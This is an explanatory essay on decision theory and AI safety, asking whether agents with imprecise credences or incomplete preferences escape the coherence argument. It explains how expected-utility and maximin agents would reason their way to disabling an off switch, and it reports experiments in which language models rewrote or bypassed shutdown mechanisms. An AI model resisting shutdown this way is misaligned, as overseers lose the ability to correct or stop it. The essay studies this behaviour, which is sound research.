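# Would modelling AI agents with imprecise credences and incomplete preferences change safety conclusions?

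## The argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. Economists use it to model people and firms, and many philosophers treat it as a theory of rational choice. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have put it to another use since the late 2000s: predicting how very capable machines would behave. The prediction rests on a short argument. Agents that depart from the theory accept losses they could have avoided. Capable agents will not do that, so they will follow the theory, and agents that follow the theory have some alarming tendencies, such as fighting attempts to switch them off. ("Agent" here covers anything that chooses between options, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software.)

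The theory has two ingredients. A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a probability: someone who thinks rain likely might have a credence of 0.8 in rain. A utility is a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence in it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with money. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Utilities then replace pounds, because money is not all that matters to a decision. In symbols, for an act $a$ and possible states of the world $s$,

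$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(s_a),$$

where $Cr$ is the credence function, $U$ the utility function, and $s_a$ what happens if the agent does $a$ in state $s$.

An expected utility maximiser ranks its options by their expected utility, using one credence function and one utility function. It need not calculate expected utilities. As Bales points out, for predicting an agent it is enough that the agent behaves as if it did.

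### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which agents behave this way. They considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so leaving the umbrella at home might be a lottery with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. An agent acts as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, known as axioms:

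- *Completeness.* For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Offered a week in Rome or a week in Oslo, it ranks one higher or values the two precisely equally.
- *Transitivity.* Preferences carry over along a chain. An agent that prefers onions to pineapple on its pizza, and pineapple to mushrooms, also prefers onions to mushrooms.
- *Continuity.* No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps all probabilities. An agent that prefers £100 to £50 and £50 to nothing will give up a sure £50 for a high enough chance of the £100, and will keep the £50 if the chance is low enough.
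- *Independence.* Mixing the same third thing into two options does not change their order. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later started from preferences alone and used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a single probability function. Neither result gives any reason to think that a particular agent, human or artificial, meets the axioms.

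### The coherence argument

The coherence argument is meant to supply that reason. Omohundro was among the first to apply it to AI, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a 2008 conference talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else others can exploit it, meaning that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. His example was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards.

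Omohundro then argued that this pressure would be stronger on machines than on people. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. A system able to inspect and rewrite its own code can look for all its weaknesses, including ones no competitor has found, and has an incentive to remove them all if doing so does not take too many resources. On his account, this process ends with the system maximising expected utility.

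Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, developed the argument in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He built it from small examples in which an agent breaks one of the rules and is certain to lose something as a result. In the first, the agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to get pineapple instead. It then swaps pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, both for free. It ends up with the mushroom slice it would have had anyway, and has one penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it could have kept.

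In another case, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails can trade an apple for a ticket that pays 0.8 of an apple on either result. It values the ticket at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it makes the trade and loses 0.2 of an apple whichever way the coin lands.

The case for independence is less obvious. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin flip that ends the game with nothing half the time, so holding both preferences violates independence. Yudkowsky describes how someone with these preferences could lose money, using a switch that selects between the two options and is initially set to the $1 million. Before the coin flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the game continues,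 the person faces a choice between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays a second penny to move the switch back.

Yudkowsky presents these as illustrations, and for the full result he refers readers to a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. The general claim, as Arbital's *Coherence theorems* puts it, is that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of outcomes must be following a dominated strategy, one that some other available strategy beats. With the safety conclusion attached, the whole argument runs:

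1. Unless an agent behaves as an expected utility maximiser, some sequence of choices will leave it with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not accept avoidable losses of this kind.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will behave as expected utility maximisers.
4. Expected utility maximisers, for almost any utility function, behave in certain dangerous ways.
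5. So sufficiently capable agents will behave in those ways, unless people design them with great care.

Bales splits the first premise into four, one for each axiom, because a money pump against circular preferences doesn't establish continuity, for example. He supports the second by arguing that commercial developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and that a system that throws away resources is not competent. He also identifies an assumption between steps 3 and 4, namely that knowing an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function is enough to predict what it will do.

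In all of Yudkowsky's cases, the agent has a definite preference between the available options and assigns a precise probability to each outcome. Its preferences or probabilities are inconsistent, and it ends up worse off as a result. None of the cases covers incomplete preferences or imprecise credences. Gustafsson (2022) has since offered money-pump arguments for every axiom, including completeness, but philosophers dispute whether the completeness argument works on artificial agents.

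### What follows for safety

Omohundro illustrated the dangers with a robot that only plays chess. Its single utility function scores every possible outcome by how much chess gets played, so every decision it faces has a best answer by that score. More space, time, energy and matter would help with chess, as they would with nearly any goal, so the robot acquires them regardless of whom it hurts. It also protects its utility function, because a future version that cared about something else would play less chess. The first safety conclusion is therefore that capable agents will pursue their goals single-mindedly, gathering resources and power along the way.

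The second is that they will resist shutdown, because an agent that has been switched off can't finish its task. Suppose that finishing a task has a utility of 10 for an agent and failing has a utility of 0, that the agent has a credence of 0.2 that its operators will shut it down first, and that disabling the off switch reduces its utility by 1. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and disabling it has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. The agent doesn't need to feel fear or hostility, or to value survival for its own sake, to make this choice.

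Language models have already done something that looks like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model working through a series of tasks is warned that starting the next one will trigger its shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally takes precedence. By late 2026 researchers were building general tools for such tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and tracks whether they stop. Some agents that didn't stop gave the reason that the task took priority, as Omohundro's argument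 would suggest. But an agent could put its task first without having a utility function, so these experiments are much stronger evidence for the behaviour than for the theory behind it.

The third conclusion is that people will not be able to exploit capable agents in ways that reveal or limit them. If an agent has circular preferences, its overseers can notice its self-defeating trades and learn that something is wrong, or use the trades to drain its resources. They can do neither if the agent has removed its own inconsistencies. Yudkowsky adds that even if a powerful system kept some inconsistencies because removing them took too much computation, humans would probably be unable to spot them. This third conclusion nearly restates premise 2 from the overseers' point of view, so it depends less than the other two on expected utility theory.

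### Preferential gaps

An expected utility maximiser has one utility function and one probability function, but an agent can lack either. It lacks a utility function if no single one fits its preferences. For example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. They might still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips.

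A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that survives some small improvement or worsening of one of them. Indifference, by contrast, gives way to a preference after any improvement, however small. A traveller who is indifferent between two trains with the same fare and arrival time will choose the cheaper one if either ticket is reduced by ten pence. The small-improvement test involves slightly improving one option and checking whether a preference appears.

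Assigning one number to each flavour cannot describe the ice cream eater's preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, pistachio would have the same utility as mint and the same utility as mint with chocolate chips. The two mint flavours would then have equal utility, but the person prefers one to the other. Preferences with at least one gap are incomplete, and an agent with incomplete preferences is not an expected utility maximiser, even if it ranks everything else.

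The difference between indifference and a preference gap shows up in behaviour, but only across several choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness holds automatically if preferences are nothing but choices and a choice must always occur, as it must for the person at the counter. But this holds only if one looks at a single choice. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone forced to choose repeatedly between options she cannot compare may choose at random, and so sometimes reverse herself. An indifferent person may do that too, but the third flavour separates the two cases. Someone indifferent between pistachio and mint would pick mint with chocolate chips over pistachio every time, while someone with a gap would still sometimes pick pistachio. Researchers can look for this pattern in an AI system without settling whether the system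 has anything like a mind.

### Imprecise credences

The second departure is to allow imprecise credences. Suppose an agent's evidence shows only that a new drug's probability of passing a trial lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An expected utility maximiser has to settle on one number, perhaps 0.5, whereas an agent with imprecise credences keeps a set of probability functions, called a credal set, which together give the drug every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member's opinion is one probability function. When new evidence arrives, the agent updates each function separately.

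The usual argument for credal sets is that a single number is often more precise than the evidence supports. The encyclopedia's example is the credence one should have that the global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. It is hard to see why this should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001.

A credal set also contains information that the range from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves out. The committee members disagree about the probability that the drug will pass, and equally about the probability that it will fail, but each member's two probabilities add up to 1. They therefore all agree that a pair of tickets, one paying £10 if the drug passes and the other paying £10 if it fails, is worth £10.

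The committee members disagree about whether to buy the first ticket. At a price of £5, its expected profit is 10 × 0.3 − 5 = −£2 according to the most pessimistic member and 10 × 0.7 − 5 = £2 according to the most optimistic. They still disagree if the prize rises by ten pence. If the agent prefers an option only when the whole committee does, it has a preferential gap between buying the ticket and declining it. This gap comes entirely from its beliefs, because its preferences over amounts of money are definite.

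An agent can have incomplete preferences without imprecise credences, or the reverse. The ice cream eater has a gap in their preferences but no uncertainty, because they know exactly which flavour they will get. The encyclopedia illustrates the reverse with an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires blue to be more probable than red, because yellow wins in both of its bets.

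A credal set fits them easily. Suppose the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the agent scores each bet by the lowest probability of winning that any committee member gives it. Red scores 1/3 and blue scores 0, while "blue or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" scores 1/3. This agent has imprecise credences but no gaps in its preferences, since it can rank any two bets by their scores. However, it violates a principle close to independence, because adding a win on yellow to both the red and blue bets reverses its preference between them. Whether imprecise credences lead to incomplete preferences thus depends on the agent's decision rule.

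The two departures therefore challenge the coherence argument at different points. Premise 1 rules out preferential gaps only if some sequence of trades harms an agent because it leaves options unranked, and rules out credal sets only if some set of bets harms an agent because it has no single probability. Even if one or both of these conditions fail, the dangerous behaviour might have other sources, and agents that begin with gaps might later fill them. The question is whether capable agents with incomplete preferences, imprecise credences or both would still pursue goals single-mindedly, resist shutdown and give their overseers nothing to exploit.

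## How an agent chooses with sets of probabilities and incomplete preferences

We need a model of how such agents choose before we can judge whether they would be dangerous. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognized that the completeness axiom was open to doubt, because a person might not always be able to decide between two options. They suggested that a theory without the axiom would need a utility with several dimensions, but set the idea aside as complicated and less satisfactory. Later researchers took it up, using several utility functions to model incomplete preferences and several probability functions to model imprecise credences.

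### Several utility functions

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, and the same expected utility whenever the agent is exactly indifferent. One of his theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) repaired it with stronger assumptions. A more basic limitation is that a single function ranks every pair of options, including pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody can recover the agent's preferences from it.

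Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoided this by using a set of utility functions, $\mathcal{U}$. The agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when every function in the set agrees:

$$X \succsim Y \iff E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The agent prefers X to Y if, in addition, at least one function gives X a strictly higher expected utility. If some functions give X a higher expected utility and others give Y a higher one, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y.

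They proved that an agent's preferences take this form if and only if those preferences are transitive, rank every option at least as good as itself, and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom. So an agent can drop completeness and keep the rest of expected utility theory nearly intact. The theorem relies on a technical restriction on the set of outcomes, which every finite set meets. Leonetti (2025) showed that a similar result fails for uncountable sets of outcomes, but this matters little for modelling an agent that distinguishes only finitely many outcomes.

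Two utility functions are enough to describe the ice cream eater, who prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint but has no preference between pistachio and either of them:

| | Pistachio | Mint | Mint with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $u_2$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both functions rank mint with chips above mint, but they rank pistachio differently. They also predict choices between gambles. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of pistachio and a 3/4 chance of mint has an expected utility of 1.5 under $u_1$ and 1.75 under $u_2$. Mint with chips scores higher under both, at 2 and 3, so the person prefers it to the lottery. If the chance of pistachio rises to 3/4, the lottery scores 2.5 and 1.25. It now beats mint with chips under $u_1$ but not under $u_2$, so the person has no preference between them. Incomplete preferences can therefore rule out a good deal of behaviour.

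The average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is the kind of function Aumann was looking for. It assigns 2 to pistachio, 1.5 to mint and 2.5 to mint with chips, which respects the one preference the person has and adds two that they lack. Dubra and colleagues point out that someone who maximises a function like this always chooses a permissible option, meaning that they prefer no other available option to it. But an observer who knew only the average would wrongly conclude that the person prefers mint with chips to pistachio.

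### Several probability functions

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a parallel treatment of beliefs in 1986. His agent has one utility function $U$ and a credal set $C$, and it ranks two options only if every probability function in the set agrees on the ranking. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call this the unanimity rule and write it as

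$$X \succsim Y \iff E_p[U(X)] \ge E_p[U(Y)] \ \text{ for every } p \in C.$$

Suppose the probability that the new drug passes its trial lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and payoffs are measured in utility. A ticket that pays 1 if the drug passes has an expected utility anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent prefers the ticket to any sure payment below 0.3, and any sure payment above 0.7 to the ticket. For payments between 0.3 and 0.7, it has a preferential gap between the ticket and the payment.

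Bewley's rule thus turns imprecise credences into incomplete preferences. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the agent can rank any two options whose results don't depend on the uncertain event, so any gaps in its preferences come from its beliefs alone. Given that assumption, independence and some basic conditions, they prove that the preferences fit a unique closed and convex credal set, meaning one that includes its endpoints and any average of its members.

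The rule compares two options under each probability function separately, so it can still rank options whose ranges overlap. Adding a sure 0.05 to the ticket moves its range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.35–0.75, and its expected value is 0.05 higher under every function in the set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, contrasts this with a cruder rule called interval dominance, under which an agent ranks two options only if their ranges don't overlap. An agent using interval dominance would not prefer the improved ticket to the original.

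An agent can also have multiple probability functions and multiple utility functions. In *A representation of partially ordered preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) use a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function. The agent prefers X to Y when X has higher expected utility under every pair. Pairs are useful when beliefs and values vary together, as they might among advisers who differ in both forecasts and aims. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) gave axioms for models with several probability functions and several utility functions, and for the special case of one probability function with several utility functions.

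### Three rules for choosing

Unanimity settles only some comparisons between pairs of options, but an agent still has to choose one from the set $A$ of available options. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this choice.

- *Maximality.* The agent may choose $a$ if no available option is better under every probability function in the set:

$$\text{there is no } b \in A \text{ such that } E_p[U(b)] > E_p[U(a)] \text{ for every } p \in C.$$

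- *E-admissibility.* The agent may choose $a$ if it is best under at least one probability function in the set:

$$\text{there is a } p \in C \text{ such that } E_p[U(a)] \ge E_p[U(b)] \text{ for every } b \in A.$$

- *Maximin expected utility.* The agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest:

$$a \in \arg\max_{b \in A} \ \min_{p \in C} E_p[U(b)].$$

These rules can all disagree even when the agent has only three options. In an example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, the agent can bet on an event, bet against it, or take a sure 0.4. Each bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The event's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75 in the paper, and the rules all disagree for 0.3 to 0.7 too.

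| Option | Expected utility if $p=0.3$ | If $p=0.5$ | If $p=0.7$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bet against it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Maximality permits all three options. It permits the sure 0.4 because neither bet is better across the whole range of probabilities. The bet on the event is worse if the event's probability is 0.3, and the bet against it is worse if that probability is 0.7. E-admissibility permits only the two bets, because at every probability at least one of them has an expected utility of 0.5 or more, so the sure 0.4 is never the best option. Maximin selects the sure 0.4, because the expected utility of either bet could be as low as 0.3.

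When there are only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same choices. An option that isn't worse under every function is at least as good under some function, and with only one alternative, that makes it best under that function. An experimenter who offers the agent only two options at a time therefore can't tell which rule it follows. An agent following E-admissibility may take the sure 0.4 over either bet alone, but will never take it when both bets are available.

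Troffaes gives a larger example with six options and a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. Maximality permits four of the options, and E-admissibility permits three. Maximin selects a sure payment of 2.35, which isn't the best option at any probability in the range. An expected utility maximiser would choose one of the three E-admissible options, depending on whether its probability of heads is below 2/5, between 2/5 and 2/3, or above 2/3. Troffaes takes this sensitivity as a reason not to pick a single probability arbitrarily.

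The rules also give different results when evidence is lacking. If the agent in the betting example learns that the event's probability is at least 0.6, all three rules select the bet on the event. If it knows nothing, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, maximality again permits three options and E-admissibility two, while maximin still selects the sure 0.4. As Troffaes notes, maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance.

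The disagreement narrows if the agent can commit to tossing a fair coin and betting on the event if it lands heads and against the event if it lands tails. This plan has an expected utility of 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever the value of *p*. It beats the sure 0.4 under every function in the set, so maximality no longer permits the sure 0.4, and maximin selects the coin toss. Seidenfeld and colleagues relate this to a theorem by the economist David Pearce: with finitely many states and options, any option that is not best under any probability function is worse than some random mixture of the others. But the coin helps a maximin agent only if the agent abides by the result. After the toss, it holds a bet with a worst-case expected utility of 0.3, and if it applied maximin again, it would swap the bet for the sure 0.4.

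### Imprecise credences with a complete ranking

A maximin agent can rank any two options by their scores, as in the Ellsberg example, so its preferences are complete however wide its credal set. The small-improvement test confirms this. The agent scores both bets at 0.3, so it is indifferent between them, but adding a guaranteed 0.01 to one bet raises its score to 0.31, and the agent then prefers it. Under Bewley's rule, an agent with the same credal set would still have no preference.

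Gilboa and colleagues show how unanimity and maximin are related. They start with an agent that ranks options by unanimity and then needs a complete ranking to act on. The complete ranking must keep every comparison that the unanimity rule already makes. It must also be cautious, meaning that the agent chooses an uncertain option over a sure one only if unanimity supports it. Together with some standard conditions, these requirements lead to maximin on the same credal set. The resulting agent is so cautious that it will give up a ticket that might be worth 0.7 for a sure 0.31. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find this unreasonable, and they discuss less pessimistic complete rankings that use only part of the credal set.

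Maximin gives an agent complete preferences but violates independence. The agent is indifferent between the bet on the event and the bet against it. Now replace each bet with a coin flip between that bet and the bet on the event. The first option is unchanged, since both sides of the coin lead to the bet on the event, and it still scores 0.3. The second becomes the coin toss described above and scores 0.5. The agent now prefers the second option, even though the same bet was mixed into both. An agent following Bewley's rule gives up completeness but keeps independence. A maximin agent is therefore not vulnerable to money pumps that exploit incomplete preferences, and those that exploit violations of independence don't work against an agent following Bewley's rule.

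We therefore cannot predict how an agent with imprecise credences will behave without knowing its decision rule. In the earlier example, the agent gets a utility of 10 for finishing its task and loses 1 if it disables its off switch. If its credence in being shut down ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, instead of being exactly 0.2, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility between 7 and 9.5, while disabling it has an expected utility of 9. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either choice. A maximin agent disables the switch, because the lowest expected utility of doing so is 9, compared with 7 for leaving it alone. Here caution about the worst case makes the agent resist shutdown, so imprecise credences are not in themselves a safety measure.

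Machine-learning researchers who build systems with credal sets face the same choice of rule. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) developed a model that predicts a set of probability distributions, which widens when few training examples resemble the case at hand. To choose a single prediction, they combined the model with a version of maximin that concentrates on large losses. In their tests, which included classification and reinforcement learning, the combination avoided catastrophic decisions and lost little average performance. The same credal sets could produce quite different decisions with another rule. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists all three rules as options for such systems. Maximality and E-admissibility are harder to build in because they may return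 several options. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that neither rule gives a single figure for how much a piece of information is worth without a further convention for selecting among the permitted options.

### Settling a gap

The philosopher Jon Williamson has argued that incomparable options would paralyse an agent with imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credal sets are partly meant to represent such incomparability. In any case, someone with no preference between two ice creams can still order one. Something other than preference then has to determine the choice, and an agent's preferences may not specify what.

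The simplest method is to choose at random, but how well this works depends on which options the agent includes. If the agent in the betting example picks with equal probability from all three options that maximality permits, its expected utility is (*p* + (1 − *p*) + 0.4)/3, or about 0.47. If it picks with equal probability between only the two bets, its expected utility is 0.5. Neither figure depends on *p*, so including the sure 0.4 lowers the agent's expected utility under every probability function it has.

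Another method is to keep the status quo unless the agent prefers an alternative. Bewley added this rule to his theory as an inertia assumption. According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), he did so because an agent without complete preferences could otherwise make a series of inconsistent decisions. With inertia, an agent that owns the drug ticket won't sell it for less than 0.7, and an agent without a ticket won't pay more than 0.3 for one. Two agents with the same beliefs and values can therefore keep different things indefinitely, just because they started with them.

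It may be unclear what the status quo is for an AI system. If an operator has already begun a shutdown, the system might treat either the shutdown or its own continued operation as the status quo. An agent with no preference between the two would let the shutdown finish in the first case and prevent it in the second, provided it lost nothing by doing so. A designer who relied on inertia would have to make sure that the agent identified the status quo correctly.

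The agent could also follow a plan that covers several choices. Someone who has turned down mint with chips to keep their pistachio might plan never to swap the pistachio for plain mint, even though they have no preference between those two flavours. Without such a plan, they could end up with plain mint when they could have had mint with chips. Under such a plan, the agent's earlier choices affect which option it picks when it has no preference, so an observer who sees only the current menu cannot predict its choice.

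Finally, an agent could settle every gap by using the same function from its set, or the same average of several. An ice cream eater who always goes by the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ will choose mint with chips over pistachio, and pistachio over mint. Their preferences are still incomplete in the sense that nothing they value favours pistachio over mint. But they behave as an expected utility maximiser, so the small-improvement test would find no gap in their choices, and any prediction that depends only on how such agents behave applies to them too.

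## Whether trained agents fit this description

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting the weights of a neural network until its outputs score well. They don't write in a preference relation or a credal set, so finding out whether the system has preferential gaps requires looking at how it behaves. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines preference in terms of choices. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. On this definition, the ice cream eater's gaps between pistachio and the two kinds of mint would show up as random choices.

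### Reasons to expect gaps

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that expected utility theory describes AI systems poorly, partly because following it can take too much computation. They cite a 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara, which shows that an agent can find choices that satisfy the theory's axioms in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. Suppose an agent values a road network according to whether a lorry could visit every town within a fixed budget. To compare two networks, it would have to solve the travelling salesman problem, which has no known fast general solution. The agent can either maximise its utility approximately and sometimes violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and do poorly on its original utility function.

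This is a good reason to doubt that real agents maximise complicated utility functions exactly, but a weaker reason to expect gaps in their preferences. A chess program can't calculate the true value of most positions, but it gives each one an estimated score and plays the move that scores highest, so its ranking has no gaps, though it is sometimes wrong.

Training data might also give agents incomplete preferences. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers from a language model, ask which is better, and use the replies to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Benavoli and colleagues point out that these annotators have to pick one answer even if they find the two incomparable. A model that imitates people with such gaps in their preferences might acquire gaps too. But the reward model gives every answer a single number. If annotators split evenly between pistachio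 and each kind of mint, it will probably score pistachio somewhere between the two mints, and further training will reward the language model for following that complete ranking. Forced choices hide the annotators' gaps, and it is unclear how many of them the finished model keeps.

No part of a neural network is set aside to hold one prior or one utility function. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) holds that a language model has no single probability for an answer. Researchers can ask the model to state a number or calculate one from its output probabilities, and the two need not agree. But lacking a single stored function is not the same as having a set of them. Every member of a credal set obeys the probability axioms, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce such a set.

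Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that gaps in an agent's preferences between tasks could be useful, even if its preferences within each task are complete. If an assistant's reward depends on its current instructions and it maximises the total over time, it has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. An assistant with no preferences between different schedules of instructions would not have this incentive, and would be more like a tool. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a design goal and acknowledge that nobody knows how to engineer it at scale, so their proposal gives little reason to expect such gaps in systems trained in the ordinary way.

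### Reasons to expect complete preferences

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some actions more than others. It is standardly modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows its current state and each action in each state earns a numerical reward. Such a process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one particular action in each state. Thornley notes that agents trained to optimality may therefore choose deterministically in every state, which would give them complete preferences on his definition. An optimal agent can still choose randomly when two actions are exactly tied, but any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie. In experiments on choices between shutdown times, ordinarily trained agents showed almost no randomness.

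The result about deterministic policies can fail if the agent can't always tell what state it is in. For example, suppose an agent chooses between pistachio and mint every day and earns a reward of 1 whenever its flavour differs from the previous day's. If it remembers yesterday's choice, it can alternate and earn 1 a day. Without memory, its only deterministic policies are to choose the same flavour every day, which earns nothing. Choosing mint with probability $q$ each day earns an average of $2q(1-q)$ a day, which is highest at $q = 0.5$.

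Now add chocolate chips to the mint, and let them be worth an extra 0.1. The average reward becomes

$$2q(1-q) + 0.1q,$$

which is highest at $q = 0.525$. The agent still chooses almost evenly, so its lack of preference has survived an improvement. If the shop sells only mint, with or without chips, the agent takes the chips every time. It therefore has a preferential gap, even though its training used a single, complete reward function and its policy as a whole maximises that reward. Finding a gap in an agent's individual choices doesn't show that nothing is being maximised overall.

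Language models resemble this forgetful agent in one respect, since they often start a conversation with no record of earlier ones. But ordinary training seldom rewards variety across conversations, and developers seldom train models until they are close to optimal. The theory is compatible with both outcomes, so experiments are needed to answer the question.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

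Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the best-known experiments in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

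They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and some random variation $\sigma$ around it, and a language model picks whichever outcome happens to score higher at that moment. How often it picks $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, measured against their combined variation:

$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \Pr(x\text{ chosen over }y)=\Phi(d).$$

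The function $\Phi$ turns $d$ into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

More capable models fitted this description better. They chose more decisively, and their preferences were less often circular, with the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes falling below 1% for the largest models. The utility they assigned to a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. This weakens the argument that a neural network contains nothing like a utility function.

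These results count against the view that language models' choices lack consistent structure, but they are much weaker evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by decisiveness, which they called a proxy. A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to leave two outcomes unranked, and when its answers vary, the fitted function treats the two outcomes as roughly equal.

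The fitted function can even match the choices of an agent with a gap in its preferences without fitting any worse. For example, plain mint could have an average utility of 0 and mint with chips an average of 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while pistachio has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula then predicts that the agent will choose mint with chips over plain mint almost every time, but will choose mint with chips over pistachio only 52% of the time and plain mint over pistachio 48% of the time. An agent with a gap would choose this way, and the method would represent its preferences as one noisy utility function.

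Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The calculation will produce an exchange rate even if a model has no preference between certain numbers of lives in different countries. The figure is evidence of a bias in the model's choices, but its precision comes from the fitting.

Later work has confirmed the good fit but questioned what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. But the same utilities did not act as incentives when the models behaved. An expected utility maximiser would work harder for outcomes it ranks higher, so this makes it harder to predict an agent's conduct from its answers to a questionnaire. Ford,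 Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, the difference between two items' prices would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The answers departed from this so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully, though the models were judging someone else's preferences.

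### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models whose weights anyone can download to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

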